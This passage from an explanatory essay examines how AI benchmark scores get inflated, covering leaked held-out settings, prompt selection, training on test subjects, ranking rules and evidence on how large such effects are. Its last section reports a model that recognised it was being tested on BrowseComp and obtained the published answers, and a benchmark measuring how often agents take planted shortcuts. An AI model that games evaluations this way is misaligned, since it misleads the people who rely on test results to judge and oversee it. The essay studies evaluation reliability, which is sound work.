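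The check also missed some cases. Three task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the held-out setting, and four programs passed with code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, this special code disappeared. The number of programs that passed rose only from seven to eight of nine, but one program's result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

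Gallego also proved that very little feedback is enough to inflate a score. Suppose a test has 48 items of 12 equally common kinds, and a program can tell the kinds apart. By chance, the test will contain more of some kinds than others. The search pairs up the kinds and, for each pair, tries a version that does better on one kind and equally worse on the other. It learns only whether that version beat the original, which shows which kind is more common in the test. After six such comparisons, it combines the choices that won. On new items the gains and losses cancel out, so the program is no better than before, but its expected score on the test rises by at least

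(σ/8) × √(m/N)

Here σ is the number of points the program can gain or lose on an item, m is the number of kinds and N is the number of items. With σ = 50 on a 100-point scale, m = 12 and N = 48, the guaranteed rise is (50/8) × √(12/48), or about 3 points. In a simulation, the rise was about 14 points.

The theory also gives a test size that is safe against any strategy. After ten rounds of yes-or-no feedback, a test needs about 530 settings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured score is no more than 10 points too high. If the search receives three exact speeds in every round, as in these experiments, the test needs about 67,000 settings, while each of Gallego's tasks had around three.

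The 26% figure is rough, because Gallego used a single chip and one run for each combination of task and model. When he repeated three of the runs, one of the original gains did not recur. The programs could also read the setting directly, which makes special treatment easier than it is for a model answering ordinary questions. The result is still a good reason to choose hidden settings that a model cannot guess. Two of the tests caught special-case code only because they used sizes that were not powers of two.

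### The score of the winning prompt

A more ordinary kind of tuning is to try many prompts and report the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open models and the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They produced one shortlist of prompts by random search and another with a program called DSPy, then scored every shortlisted prompt on a separate set of questions. The top score on that set was, on average, between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value.

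Luck probably doesn't explain most of that gap. The reference value is a weighted average over the whole shortlist, and the weights are only slightly higher for better prompts. If one prompt scores 40% and another 30%, they get 52.5% and 47.5% of the weight. A developer who deploys the best prompt may well do better than that average.

Another of their estimates gives a fairer comparison. They chose the best prompt on one part of the questions, scored it on the rest, and averaged the results over repeated random splits. The table shows how far each estimate was above the reference value, in percentage points.

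| Questions and search method | Winner's own score | Repeated splits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Choosing and scoring on the same questions therefore seems to add a little under one point. This estimate may be slightly too high, because choosing on fewer questions will sometimes pick a worse prompt. Still, one point is more than the gap between many neighboring systems on a leaderboard. SIREN, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, also keeps choosing and scoring separate, and adds confidence intervals that account for the choice of prompt.

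### Training on enough subjects to come first

A developer who has the test items can gain far more by training on them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to take first place. They assumed that the developer's model would then score 100% on those parts and the same as before on the others. They repeated the calculation for each model, using published results for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks.

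How much a developer can gain depends on how the leaderboard combines the parts. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it equals or beats on each part, averaged across the parts. Under pairwise majority, first place goes to a model that equals or beats each rival on at least half of the parts.

| Ranking rule | Median number of MMLU subjects (of 57) | Median number of BIG-Bench Hard tasks (of 24) |
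|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average is easy to manipulate because a few big improvements can raise it a lot. Raising one subject from 40% to 100% adds as much as raising six subjects by ten points each. Under mean win rate, the gain from the same jump depends only on how many rivals the model overtakes on that subject.

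These medians describe typical models, and a developer near the top needs a smaller gain to reach first place. Three of the 22 models could rank first by average score after training on at most five MMLU subjects. Only one could rank first by mean win rate, and that must be the model already in first place, since it needs no training.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of parts that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact solution for both of these tests.

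The counts probably overstate the protection too. Anyone with the answers to 16 subjects of MMLU can easily get the other 41, since they are in the same public dataset. Training on more subjects takes more resources and raises the risk of detection, but a developer willing to train on a third of a test may well be willing to train on all of it. The ranking rule helps most when a developer can get only some of the items.

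### Evidence that the effect is small

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs that developers had actually made the gains that these calculations show are possible. They, most of them at Epoch AI, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, using a formula much like the two-parameter model but with whole benchmarks in place of items. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale.

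They then counted a benchmark as a likely target for optimization if at least one of eight leading AI developers had published a score on it. They compared nine such benchmarks with ten that none of the developers had reported, all from 2024 or later. Models looked more capable on the first group, as they would if developers were gaming it, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate.

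Even that gap may be due to chance. When the researchers divided the benchmarks at random, an average of 22% of the divisions produced a gap at least as large. The figure ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale.

This makes a large general effect unlikely, but the test could easily miss a moderate one. It used only 19 benchmarks, and a developer may optimize for a benchmark without publishing a score. Ho and colleagues also deliberately avoided systems heavily tuned for a single benchmark. An average over many models and tests is weak evidence about one developer on one test, such as Meta with its Llama 4 variants on LMArena.

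Scale AI's GSM1k study (2024) compared each model's score on GSM8K with its score on about 1,200 new arithmetic problems, which people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that scores around 80%, a gap of less than about three points could be due to chance with tests of this size.

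Because filters for matching text miss reworded items, some developers now check for similar meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those from GSM8K, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks alike in substance.

### Practicing the task without seeing the items

A comparison like GSM1k detects memorization of particular problems but not training on thousands of other school arithmetic problems, because that training helps equally with the old and new items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". The developer chooses training data based on what the test requires, but the data contain none of its items.

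One study found that newer models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both had been trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar questions before testing, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Much of it had apparently come from better preparation for this kind of test.

Suppose model A scores 60% on an arithmetic test and model B scores 70%. After identical practice, A reaches 75% and B only 72%. B had probably already done most of that practice, and A is the better learner. Whether B's original lead counts as gaming depends on what the test is for, as with training on a Kiswahili grammar. B was better at arithmetic, but its score overstated its general reasoning ability.

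Optimising for known items is hard to police, because making a model good at useful tasks is a developer's job. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that raising scores is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do it than how to create meaningful benchmarks. Giving every model the same practice before testing is a good solution for research on models with public weights, but it is much less practical for closed models, which outsiders usually cannot train on equal terms. It also measures how well a model could perform after more training, while most customers want to know how it performs as sold.

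### Can the ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

Hardt takes the most optimistic view of reusing test sets. Researchers have reused public test sets for decades, against statisticians' advice, and the field has still progressed rapidly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" for this reason.

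His explanation, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that rankings hold up far better than scores. The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures did not carry over between datasets.

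A test can be useful even if everyone has overfitted to it. If repeated use adds five points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the best model still comes first. Language model benchmarks show some of the same stability, and Epoch AI reports that they rank models in largely the same order. But those models differ widely in strength, so this is weaker evidence about how reliably benchmarks rank close competitors.

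But language models don't all get the same preparation. Every design in the ImageNot experiment learned from the same data, but AI companies choose their own training data and rarely disclose them. One company may gain ten points from practice and another two. Hardt accepts this and proposes giving all models equal practice to correct for it.

He also concedes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate over three tasks. Model Y beats model X on the first two and loses to it on the third, so Y leads. Then two weak models join, finishing below both X and Y on the first two tasks but between them on the third. X now wins seven of its nine comparisons and Y wins six, so X takes the lead although neither model has changed.

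A company could therefore manipulate the rule that was hardest to manipulate by training if it entered weak models of its own. HELM originally used mean win rate but switched to average scores for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are included. The case for trusting rankings is strong when models have trained on the same data and take a single test, but much weaker for two closely matched commercial models on a combined leaderboard.

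### Finding the answers during the test

Equal practice also doesn't stop a model from finding the answers while taking the test. In 2026 Anthropic investigated how Claude Opus 4.6 had performed on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a few cases the model came across answers that others had published. In two more it suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and obtained the answers. Correcting for these cases lowered its overall score by less than one percentage point.

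That is reassuring about this score, but the share of items on which a model cheats is only a rough guide to how much it gains. Suppose a model can solve 85% of a test without cheating and looks up the answers to 2% of the items. If it picks those items at random, its score rises by only 0.3 points, because it would have solved most of them anyway. If it looks up only answers it couldn't have worked out, it gains the full two points, which could move it past several rivals.

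Cheating rates also depend heavily on how easy cheating is. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often AI agents take optional shortcuts that researchers planted in machine-learning tasks. The results can show which agents are more willing to cheat, but those agents may cheat at a different rate on a test where shortcuts are rare or hard to find.
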